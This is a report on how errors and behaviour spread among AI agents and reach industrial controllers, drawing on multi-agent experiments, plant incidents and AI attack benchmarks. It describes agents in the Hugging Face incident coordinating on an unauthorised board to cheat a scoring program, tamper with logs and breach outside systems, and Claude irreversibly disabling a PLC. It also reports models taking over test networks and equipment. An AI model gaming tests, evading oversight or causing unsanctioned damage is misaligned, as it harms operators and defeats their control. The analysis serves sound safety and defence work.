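Xie and colleagues tested six popular software frameworks for building groups of agents. Two arranged the agents in a chain, two in a star with a supervisor at the centre, and two in a mesh where agents broadcast to one another. They planted one false but plausible notice about data moving to a new source in the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents whose output repeated the claim or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, even where some agents were reviewers or quality checkers.

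In the star networks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted in the supervisor reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A supervisor can filter its workers' mistakes, but no other agent can filter the supervisor's.

The five-in-six result probably overstates the danger from ordinary mistakes, because the researchers put the notice in the agent's system-level instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they inserted a plain false claim through ordinary messages instead, it reached the final output in few or no runs in most settings, with a maximum of 46.7% in one framework. A claim worded to look official or urgent reached the final output in at least 76.7% of runs in every framework except one. Ordinary errors in a plant could look just as official, because an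 agent may pass on a mistaken value in the format of an approved work order.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares three structures in which some agents are faulty. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 points in a flat group and 23.7 points in a linear chain. The paper's explanation is that an agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of an answer and can notice when one differs. This fits the star results as long as the faulty agent is a worker.

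Seeing several versions doesn't help if they all contain the same error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies, built on three models from the Qwen family. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the researchers put false facts into the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when the false facts went into one agent's input.

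This suggests that a plant should check its shared data first. A wrong cross-section in the common file could do more damage than the same mistake in one agent's notes, and adding more agents that read the file would not help. A more capable model may not help either. The largest of the three models was the most accurate when the input had no errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points, depending on the arrangement, when the shared input was false.

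Yu and colleagues also showed how to measure something like the gain in the feedback model. They compared each agent's output with and without a planted error to estimate how strongly the agent responded, then combined the estimates along the path messages took. The predictions ranked the set-ups well, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. The predictions were less reliable for the size of an effect, and the estimates needed about 100 measurements per agent to become reasonably stable. An engineer could use this approach to decide which agent to fix first, but not to guarantee that an error would stay below a given limit.

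*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations of models, tasks and agent structures. It reported that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. These frequently quoted figures need caution because they estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the number of extra mistakes. The groups of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

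The independent agents in that experiment also did not communicate with each other. A program joined their answers without comparing them, so the 17.2 can't measure errors passing from agent to agent. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance. The experiment supports checking the combined answer, but it provides little evidence about how fast an error spreads.

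These experiments used questions, calculations, coding and office tasks. None measured agents that run for months on plant data, where errors might build up in shared records or people might correct them between shifts. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between shared and single inputs, probably transfer to plants better than the percentages do.

### Verifier agents and circuit breakers

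Verifiers, which are agents that check other agents' work, did not reliably stop the planted error in the six frameworks. Asking agents to review their own output did little better. In a separate set of tests by Xie and colleagues, covering both plain and disguised false claims, self-review kept the error out of the final result in 32% of runs on average.

The researchers then put a checking program between the agents. It split each message into individual claims and compared them with claims it had already confirmed. It blocked contradictions and sent them back for correction, and in its stricter settings it looked up evidence for uncertain claims. This kept the error out of 89% to 94% of runs, depending on the setting.

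Blocking was essential to this result. When the researchers left the checks running but stopped the program from blocking messages or sending them back, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. This version still used nearly five times as much text processing as the undefended system. A verifier that only logs a warning, while the next agent continues with the original message, therefore offers almost no protection.

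The checking program included a circuit breaker, which is software engineers' term for a rule that cuts off a failing component instead of letting other components keep calling it. After a fixed number of failed corrections, the program dropped the false claim and let the rest of the message through, which also prevented endless retries. Two cruder defences, one that checked whole messages and one that checked which agent could pass work to which, kept the error out of 79% and 76% of runs. But they often did this by stopping the work, and only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result that was free of the error.

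Stopping the work may be acceptable for a weekly report, but it is not always safe when a plant may depend on the result, as the tank example shows. Thorough checking also takes time. In the strictest setting, a successful run took 218 seconds on average, compared with 92 for self-review. In the standard fault, the level in the example tank rises 36 cm during those 218 seconds. That delay might be tolerable for a proposal about tomorrow's setpoint, but it would be too long when responding to an alarm.

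Reid and colleagues list some simpler controls. A fixed rule can reject any proposed level outside a set range, and the system can save checkpoints so that people can return the agents to an earlier state. They also advise comparing the final output with the original request, since the result can be wrong even if every agent did its own part correctly. Their first suggestion is to consider whether the task needs an autonomous agent at all. A fixed sequence of steps that uses a language model only to read the planner's note would remove several of the handoffs where an error could enter.

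### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can spread behaviour as well as false statements. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on a message board nobody had authorised.

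About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although each ran in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it separate. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked.

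In the network model's terms, the designers intended k to be zero, but the message board made it very large because one post could reach every agent that read the board. A plant could make the same mistake if its network diagram shows two agents as separate but both can write to the same folder or maintenance log.

About 58% of agents joined, but this share does not measure p, because agents could read many posts over several days and some might have attacked without reading any. If they ran on the same or similar models and faced the same test, they might also have arrived at similar behaviour independently. The messages show that agents shared methods and divided up work, but not how many would have cheated without the board.

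The records also have limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' own accounts were not fully reliable. To trace an error from one agent to another, a plant would need the systems that carry the agents' messages to keep logs that the agents cannot edit.

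## By what routes could such an error reach a valve, a pump or a breaker?

An error that has spread among agents does physical damage only if a write path connects it to equipment. Plant staff usually know which agents they have allowed to change setpoints or programs, but they are less likely to know which ones can change a controller's behaviour indirectly, through data, people, shared services or the simultaneous reactions of other sites.

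### A direct setpoint change

An error takes the shortest path only if the agent arrives at a wrong number, its account has permission to write that number, the PLC accepts it, and nobody corrects it in time. A simple range limit would stop the 60 m setpoint.

Limits are much less effective against wrong values that look plausible. Suppose the PLC rejects any setpoint outside 4 to 7.8 m and any single change larger than 0.2 m. An agent that overestimates demand could raise the setpoint by 0.2 m every hour, from 6 m to 7.8 m in nine hours, without breaking either rule.

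An agent can also send a correct value to the wrong place. Control systems identify each data point by a short name called a tag. If two tanks have tags that differ by one character, an agent could send one tank the setpoint meant for the other. The value is in range and the account is authorised, so neither check would stop the command.

CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. But an operator who gets nine separate requests for a 0.2 m change might well approve all nine, unless the screen also shows the total change since morning.

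### A faulty program in the controller

More has to go wrong before a faulty program reaches the PLC. The agent has to write bad code, the engineer who reads it has to miss the fault, the trial on a simulated tank has to leave it undetected, and somebody has to load the code into a controller whose key switch permits programming. But once the program is running, the fault can stay hidden for months.

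For example, an agent might draft a level-control program that works as long as the sensor does. If the sensor's cable breaks, the program treats the missing signal as a level of 0 m and opens the inlet fully. An engineer who tests the program at every level from 1 m to 9 m will find nothing wrong. Four months later a digger cuts the cable, and the tank starts filling at 1 m every ten minutes while the screen shows it as empty. If the 8 m alarm uses the same sensor, it does not sound, and the only automatic protection left is the trip, which has its own sensor.

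Engineers can test for a broken cable if they think of it. CISA says that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in the data for AI systems, and that capturing them requires the operators' own expertise. Simulation has a similar weakness. Chigullapally and colleagues say that a robotic arm trained by trial and error can work flawlessly in simulation and then apply the wrong grip on the factory floor. The faulty program would pass every test on a simulated tank whose sensor never fails.

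The best-known example of software interfering with PLCs is the Stuxnet attack. As Chigullapally and colleagues describe it, the worm manipulated the PLCs that controlled uranium centrifuges and destroyed equipment while evading detection. This shows how much damage a controller can do when its behaviour changes, but it is weak evidence about accidents, because the attackers chose changes that would cause damage and hid them.

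A plant might also acquire this write path through equipment it buys, even if it never sets up an agent itself. CISA expects suppliers to offer more "intelligent devices" that use AI for engineering and for modifying control, and it warns that suppliers who keep details secret can leave plants unaware of functions that alter normal engineering work. It advises plants to have the contract set out the details of AI features and give them the right to switch those features off.

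### False data

Many plants run an optimiser, a program that uses measurements, prices and forecasts to calculate the best setpoints, which it passes to the controllers. An agent with no access to any controller may still be able to change the data the optimiser reads. For an error to reach equipment this way, the agent has to store a wrong value, the optimiser has to accept it as a measurement, and the resulting setpoint has to fall within the controller's limits.

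An agent that tidies the historian might fill a four-hour gap in the tank's level readings with zeros. If the level was 6 m for the other 20 hours, the daily average would come out as 5 m. An optimiser that aims for an average of 6 m might then raise the setpoint to 7 m. The PLC still reads the true level directly from the sensor, but it compares that level with the wrong setpoint. Marking the gap as missing would have prevented the error, provided the optimiser could handle missing values.

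Something similar may have happened at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008. According to the journalist Krebs (2008), an engineer updated software on a business-network computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The engineer did not know that the update synchronised data between the computer and the control system. An emergency shutdown followed and lasted 48 hours. Garabito, in *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, quotes a newspaper's explanation that restarting the updated computer reset data on the control system, and that safety systems responded to the missing data as if cooling water had dropped.

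The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the first official account, describes a real drop in the reactor's water level. The reactor was at full power when it lost its feedwater, the water that pumps return to the reactor vessel. It shut down automatically when the level fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Two standby systems started when the level reached 35 inches below zero, and they refilled the vessel after it had fallen to about 60 inches below. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so roughly 90 inches (2.3 m) of water still covered it at the lowest point. One of the standby systems delivered an unsteady flow until operators took manual control.

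The plant sent that notification within three hours of the shutdown, when the cause was still under investigation. It does not mention software, so only the press account connects the shutdown to the update. Both accounts could be true if the reset data disturbed the equipment that controls the feedwater rather than the safety system's own sensors. False data would then have caused a real loss of water, and the safety system would have responded correctly. This inference fits the recorded levels better than the newspaper's explanation. It would also make the event more serious, because a loss of feedwater is a physical fault that standby equipment has to correct, whereas an unnecessary shutdown mainly interrupts production.

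According to Krebs, an office computer could affect a reactor because a program copied data between two networks. The person who installed the update that triggered the copying did not know about it. An agent installing the same update would also have lacked this information, unless someone had recorded the link where the agent could read about it. The company later removed the links between the networks.

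### A misled operator

An agent that misleads an operator can move equipment without any access to the control system. The operator is authorised to give the command, so passwords and firewalls will not block it. The error reaches the equipment if the agent's account of the plant is misleading, the operator has no time or reason to check it, and the resulting action is wrong for the plant's actual state.

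Suppose an agent summarises the night's log for the morning shift as "inlet valve sticking, tank filling too slowly". The valve did stick, but the night shift freed it at 4 am. The morning operator, relying on the summary, opens a bypass pipe around the valve. The PLC closes the inlet valve as the level rises, but it has no control over the bypass, and the tank keeps filling. CISA warns that language models can give operators plausible but false information. Here the agent invented nothing but left out that the valve had been freed, so an operator who checked each statement against the log could find support for all of them and still get the wrong picture.

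Too many messages can also mislead the operator. If an agent watches 50 control loops and raises one false alert per loop in each eight-hour shift, the operator receives one about every ten minutes. The operator can manage that rate, but learns that most alerts mean nothing. When a brief dip in the electricity supply then disturbs all 50 loops, 50 alerts arrive together, far above IChemE's alarm flood threshold of ten in ten minutes.

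Shortly after 2 pm on 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, and the operators' screens did not show the failure. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Without alarms, the operators believed their network was healthy, even when people outside the control room telephoned about signs of trouble. Other lines overloaded, and soon after 4 pm the blackout spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off power to about 50 million people.

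The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout also blamed poor tree trimming and inadequate support from the regional grid coordinators, so the software fault was only one cause. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the alarm server and thought they had fixed it, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen. An agent that maintains IT systems would make the same mistake if it checked only whether a server was running again.

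People sometimes notice a frozen system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bulletin on Hatch also covers Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, where an operator saw on the same day that displays in the control room had stopped updating. Rebooting them did not help, but the staff knew not to rely on them, and the reactor stayed at full power. Designers can make a freeze easier to spot by displaying a value that normally changes every second.

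### A lost service or a defensive reaction

An agent can also stop a plant by disabling a service the plant depends on, without sending the plant a command or a false reading. This happens only if the plant has no working substitute and either the equipment fails without the service or people decide they can't safely continue.

On 19 August 2006, Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama lost both of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor core. *NRC Information Notice 2007-15* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007) attributes this to excessive traffic on the plant's internal network, which made the controllers of the pumps' variable-speed drives stop responding. A PLC in a water-treatment system on the same network failed at the same time, although it was designed with a duplicate. Losing the pumps left the reactor with high power and low flow, a condition in which this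 type of reactor can become unstable, and the operators shut it down by hand as their procedures required. According to a letter from the Commission to Congress (2007), the reactor was at 40% power when it was shut down, and the pumps were not safety equipment.

Traffic can disable a controller because a basic network of this kind sends some messages to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. With enough messages, a device responds late or locks up. Tests at the site showed that the existing network, which carried only 10 megabits a second, could deliver enough traffic to disable the drive controllers.

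Investigators never established where the traffic came from. The PLC might have failed first and flooded the network, or traffic from somewhere else might have disabled both the PLC and the drives. Information from the PLC's supplier suggested the second explanation. The company disconnected the drives from the network before restarting the reactor, and later installed firewalls to limit the traffic that reached them.

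A read-only agent could cause the same kind of failure. If it requests readings from every controller once a second instead of once a minute, it sends 60 times as many requests, and automatic retries can multiply them further. CISA describes a hypothetical AI system for generator maintenance, in which data collection may use at most 80% of the network's capacity. A network-wide limit like this might not protect equipment like the Browns Ferry drives, because a weak controller could lock up well before the network is full. It would be safer to test how much traffic each controller can handle and base the limit on the weakest one.

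On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast, discovered ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, on its business computers. The attack had locked only those computers, but operators shut down the pipeline's pumps and valves as a precaution against it spreading to the control systems. The company began to restart the pipeline five days later. Chigullapally and colleagues cite the resulting fuel disruption as an example of a cascade. An agent that accidentally damaged a business network could force the same decision if staff could not quickly tell how far the damage extended.

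A backup can prevent such a stop. On the day of the Hatch shutdown, the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant lost its dedicated telephone line to the regulator, but it had other working telephones, and the reactor stayed at full power.

CISA lists autonomous defence of both IT and OT systems among the possible uses of AI on business networks. A defensive agent might deliberately interrupt service by isolating or restarting a device that behaves suspiciously. In a plant, this causes harm if the agent mistakes normal behaviour for an intrusion, has authority over a controller or something the controller needs, and acts when the process cannot tolerate the interruption.

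Suppose an engineer loads a legitimate but unannounced program change at night, and the agent responds by cutting the tank's PLC off from the network. The PLC still holds the level at 6 m. But if the 8 m alarm relies on that network to reach the control room and the standard fault then begins, the operator won't receive the alarm, and the trip will be the only protection left.

The agent might restart the PLC instead. If the inlet valve opens whenever it loses its signal, and inflow then exceeds outflow by the usual 600 m³ an hour, a three-minute restart raises the level by 30 cm, which does no harm. But a PLC can't respond to messages while it restarts, and an agent that mistook the lack of response for another sign of intrusion might restart it repeatedly. Ten restarts in a row would keep the valve open for 30 minutes and raise the level to the trip at 9 m.

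### Many sites at once

In the sixth route, several sites respond to the same signal in the same way, faster than the system connecting them can adjust. Each response can be sensible by itself.

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load, more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor, left the grid in northern Virginia almost at once. A fault on a high-voltage line had caused a series of brief voltage dips as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. The data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers. Some had equipment that counted the dips and switched over after three within a minute, and this shared rule helped make many separate switches happen almost together. The grid then had more power than its customers were using, so its voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid stayed stable, but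 a larger simultaneous drop could be harder to manage.

Agents controlling tanks could react in the same way. For example, 20 tanks might each take 300 m³ an hour from one pipeline, with copies of the same agent controlling their inlets. Suppose all the agents receive a false notice that the liquid is contaminated, and each closes its inlet. One closure would leave only 5% of the pipeline's flow to go elsewhere, but 20 would leave all 6,000 m³ an hour with no outlet, and the pressure would rise until the pumps stopped or a relief valve opened.

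If each agent waited a random time of up to half an hour, one inlet would close every 90 seconds on average, and the pipeline's operators would have time to slow the pumps. But if the notice were true, each tank would take in an average of 75 m³ of contaminated liquid before its inlet closed. A pipeline company might accept this for a minor quality problem but not for a dangerous one.

Sites may also react in the same way because their devices share a model, even if their operators don't know it. CISA reports that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. One update could change the behaviour of every device of that type on the same day. Operators who tested only their own plant's device would not see the combined effect.

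### What the precedents prove

The three cases that began inside a company's own systems show most directly that ordinary digital faults can affect physical processes. Browns Ferry is the best documented, because the regulator's notice identifies the equipment and describes tests that reproduced the failure. FirstEnergy's frozen alarms affected the grid through its operators' inaction. The evidence from Hatch is weaker because the account of its software cause comes from the press. Colonial began with an attack and the Virginia event with an electrical fault, so they are better evidence of how a precaution can spread harm than of how a software error reaches equipment.

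None of these events involved an AI agent, and they can't show how often such crossings happen. Investigators report on an update that precedes a reactor shutdown, but nobody counts the updates that don't affect the plant, so there is no rate to compare with an agent's.

Crossings may become more common with agents, which can make changes at any hour and across many systems. CISA says that AI can also increase the risk of cascading failures by coupling actions more tightly. But an agent might prevent some crossings. It could search the documentation for hidden data links before every update, or point out that an alarm system has been silent for an unusually long time. A plant might also add checks for an agent that it never applied to its staff, and those checks would catch human errors too.

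The balance probably depends on whether the agent needs new connections. If it takes over an engineer's updates, uses the same links and makes the same errors at the same rate, the risk of an error crossing into the control network stays about the same. If the plant opens a new link into that network for the agent, other faults can use the link too, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Engineers can assess each link without predicting how the agent will behave, by asking what would happen if the other end sent wrong values, no values or far too many messages.

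### A cascade at the example tank

Several routes can combine in one event. In this invented case, a technician repairs the tank's level sensor and writes in the maintenance log, "Level sensor found 1.5 m high, adj.", where "adj." means "adjusted". The sensor now reads correctly, and the PLC is holding the level at 6 m. A maintenance agent reads the note the next day, and three agents and the PLC then act in turn.

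| Step | What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maintenance agent reads "adj." as "needs adjusting" and concludes that the sensor still reads 1.5 m too high | A log form with a box for "repair complete" |
| 2 | It writes "true level = displayed level − 1.5 m" in the shared file of plant facts | An engineer's approval for new entries |
| 3 | A scheduling agent, told to keep 6 m in the tank, calculates that it holds only 4.5 m and requests a setpoint of 7.5 m | A comparison with the recorded flows in and out |
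| 4 | A third agent checks that 7.5 m is within its permitted range of 4 to 7.8 m and sends it to the PLC | A limit on the size of one change, or an operator's approval |
| 5 | The PLC opens the inlet valve | An operator who questions the change and restores the old setpoint |

Only the first step contains a misreading. The scheduling agent's arithmetic is correct, the third agent follows its rule, and the PLC runs its program as the engineers intended. Once the false entry is in the shared file, the error can reach the valve without another mistake if the checks that would catch it are missing.

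The historian's records could have exposed the misreading. When the technician adjusted the sensor, the recorded level fell by 1.5 m between one reading and the next. The tank can't lose 150 m³ that quickly, so the drop must have come from the adjustment. The maintenance agent had permission to read those records, but nobody had told it to check repair notes against them.

Inflow exceeds outflow by 600 m³ an hour, so the extra 150 m³ enters the tank in 15 minutes. The PLC then reduces the inflow and holds the level at 7.5 m. The operator's screen shows a level that matches its setpoint, with a note from the scheduling agent, "corrected for sensor error". The 8 m alarm has not sounded and the trip has not acted. If the standard fault began now, the tank would overflow in 25 minutes instead of 40.

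## What have AI agents done in industrial systems so far?

The public record contains nothing quite like the invented cascade at the tank. It does include a few AI systems doing the work their owners gave them, a larger number of laboratory tests in which researchers told models to attack equipment, and some real intrusions in which people used models as tools. It would be a mistake to add these together, because a success rate from tests in which researchers asked for damage is weak evidence of how often a well-meant agent would cause damage by accident, and we can learn little about attackers from a year without incidents in production.

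### AI at work in plants

Probably the best-known learned controller in production runs a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan. In 2022, the plant's owner and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, let an AI control the column for 35 days, with no operator making the adjustments. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. The owner adopted it for regular use in 2023. Most plants do not seem to have given a language-model agent this much control over normal adjustments.

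A trial of that length is only modest evidence of safety. If the 35 days passed without a dangerous failure, and each day was much like the next, the owner could be 95% confident only that such failures came less often than about once every 12 days. The years of use since then should narrow that uncertainty considerably, if the companies publish failures as well as successes. The result also doesn't carry over to agents built on language models, because they can fail in ways this kind of controller can't. The controller turns measurements from one column into adjustments to the same column, while a language-model agent could misunderstand "adj." in a maintenance log and file a false correction.

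Language models have a longer record of programming PLCs than of acting as controllers. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih et al., 2024) had models write controller programs and used compilers, other automatic checkers and user feedback to correct them. This raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%. Checkers like these compare a program with its specification, so they would miss the tank's broken-cable fault if the specification didn't cover it.

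Suppliers now sell agents for this sort of work. Siemens, for example, announced a set for industrial automation in May 2025. Announcements describe what a product is for, but a plant would also want to know how often the product's output was wrong and who caught the errors. Krans and Idzikowski noted that most deployments still only monitor.

A research agent described in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) goes much further. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained it to decide, without human approval, when to restart parts of a plant under attack. The agent uses six counts of network traffic to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset every computer in the supervisory and control networks at once. A reset can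 briefly interrupt production.

The agent has never been used on live equipment. The researchers built a software replica of a small industrial network, attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time and recorded the traffic in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. The best of their three trained agents did almost as well as one that could see the true state of the whole network, but it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant would not have. The researchers did not study other networks or kinds of attack, and left operational safety to future work.

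The results also come from a network under frequent attack, but a real plant might go months without an attack. Suppose the agent makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and wrongly orders a reset once in 1,000 decisions. A network with no intruder would then have about three needless resets a day. Pogorelec mentions no published error rate from the KTH team for a quiet network, which is the first figure a plant manager would need.

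### An accepted command is not yet a physical effect

The most informative laboratory attack is *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a hardware-in-the-loop benchmark, meaning that real controllers run against a simulated process. It connected PLCs from four manufacturers to each of four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated mixing vessel and a group of four linked tanks. Agents built on five language models then tried to push each process into a harmful state and keep it there. Every combination of PLC, process and model ran three times, for a total of 240 runs, each limited to 100 actions and one hour.

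The researchers gave the agent the PLC's network address, a description of the process, the goal and some feedback on the process. They withheld the PLC's program and the list showing what each stored value controlled. They scored each run by applying fixed rules to recorded network traffic and process data, so an agent could not earn credit just by claiming success.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
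|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read a valid value from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 |
| Wrote a value that the process actually uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agent's write was accepted in 59% of runs, but the lasting physical effect followed in only 31%, so a test that stopped at the accepted write would have overstated success. The rates differ because the control loop can reverse a write. If someone writes "valve open" to the example tank's PLC while the level is above the setpoint, the program may close the valve again a fraction of a second later. The process may also never use the written value, or the write may move the process briefly without keeping it in the harmful state. In the heater task, the agent had to hold the temperature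 above 130°C, but an automatic trip forced cooling once it passed 135°C.

Even the last row of the table does not describe an accident. For the single tank, the goal was a level above 85%. In the example tank that would be 8.5 m, which is above the alarm level but below the trip level, and nothing would have spilled. The simulated processes are also much simpler than a real plant, and there was no operator who might notice the rising level and step in. On the other hand, the agents started with almost no knowledge of the controllers, while a plant's own agent would often have that knowledge.

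GPT 5.5 reached the harmful state in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models did so in between 10% and 31% of theirs. GPT 5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every pairing of PLC and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts for only nine of the 16 pairings. Some of the difference between models may come from training to refuse rather than skill, because Zhou and colleagues counted an explicit refusal to attack as a failed run. All five models are older than the strongest ones on sale by the autumn of 2026, so the rates are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what current models can do.

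The benchmark is also relevant to intended use, because its hardest task is an ordinary control problem with a malicious target. The agent had to keep one tank above 85% and another between 45% and 60% while the levels affected each other. Of 33 runs that had found a value the process uses, 11 solved the task. The agents were also allowed to experiment, whereas an operator would not let a new controller learn what a valve does by trial and error. The successful GPT 5.5 runs typically needed 38 actions before the effect lasted.

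### From the office network to the machinery

In PLCBench, the agent could reach the PLC from the start. An outside attacker usually has to cross an office network first, and for some time models got stuck at that step.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated industrial attack called Cooling Tower, which has seven steps according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT part, so the result reveals little about its ability to attack the industrial part. GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the IT part. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the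 model started with access to them.

Better defences do not necessarily stop newer models. AISI later built a hardened office network with no deliberately planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than about 15 hours. No security team was watching, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also contained no industrial equipment. But IT steps had blocked models at Cooling Tower in April, and by December such steps looked like much less of an obstacle.

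Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting and defence contractor, tested whether AI models could attack an industrial network from its outer boundary through to the physical equipment. Its test laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of the company's attack objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it.

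The models also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' screen, saw that nothing had happened, found the version in use and took over the control-room display. It then worked out that one gateway already had live connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had found. It also described the possibility of commanding the controllers while showing operators false readings. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that the test did not show a real operator being deceived by such readings.

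Some defences worked, at least for a while, though the models often found ways around them. Firewalls, separated networks and security software slowed the models or flagged their actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote motor start.

Booz Allen's eight-out-of-eight result came from a test in which people approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade report. The approvals probably slowed the models, but they also gave experts a chance to stop a bad action, so we can't tell from the test what the same models would have done alone. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the factory, and it did not name the two models it used, which makes the work hard for others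 to repeat.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a product the company sells to mislead attacking AI systems, and company tests in which its defensive methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%. The company also has a partnership with OpenAI to deploy AI for government and business customers. These interests don't make the results wrong, and AISI, which sells no security products, has found capabilities consistent with them. But the eight successes are better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they would work.

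The most common claim across these tests is that agents make the work faster. In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks on a model of a water-treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The account comes from Claude's developer, and the comparison is with an estimate rather than the measured time of a human team doing the same job. The researchers had also built some of the attack tools in advance.

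### A controller destroyed by accident

The experiment most relevant to accidents was designed to study attacks. The security company Forescout tested whether Claude could adapt a known attack on one model of PLC to a similar model. The researchers supplied the working attack, a copy of the second PLC's internal software and the device itself.

Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help. The researchers steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied technical context, and the last stage of the main task alone took eight and a half hours. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, emphasized how Claude could help hackers. That is a fair reading of where the trend might lead, but a less fair reading of this test.

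Then the researchers asked Claude to extend the attack. It wrote and tried a series of more complex programs on the PLC, and one of them permanently disabled the device by writing to the wrong part of its memory. Nobody had asked Claude to disable the device, but it was following its instructions and had permission to use the equipment.

At the example tank, losing the PLC this way would be worse than loading a faulty program, because there would be no working controller on which to restore a backup. The inlet valve would stay in its lost-signal position until somebody replaced the PLC or moved the valve by hand. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking a wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller. One destroyed device isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and Claude was doing something far riskier than adjusting a setpoint. Still,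 this is the clearest case in these tests of an agent doing unintended, irreversible damage to industrial hardware.

### Real intrusions

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water utility that serves Monterrey, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the attacker seems to have been looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway between the office network and the industrial equipment as an important target. The attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, but Claude's attempts to log in failed because the utility had chosen decent passwords.

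Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated the intrusion and found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems. It also found that the models had produced no new kind of industrial attack, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The models sped up the use of publicly available methods, including by writing a 17,000-line program for use inside the office network. A person chose the victims and gave the orders throughout, so Monterrey is a case of AI helping an attacker rather than an agent acting alone.

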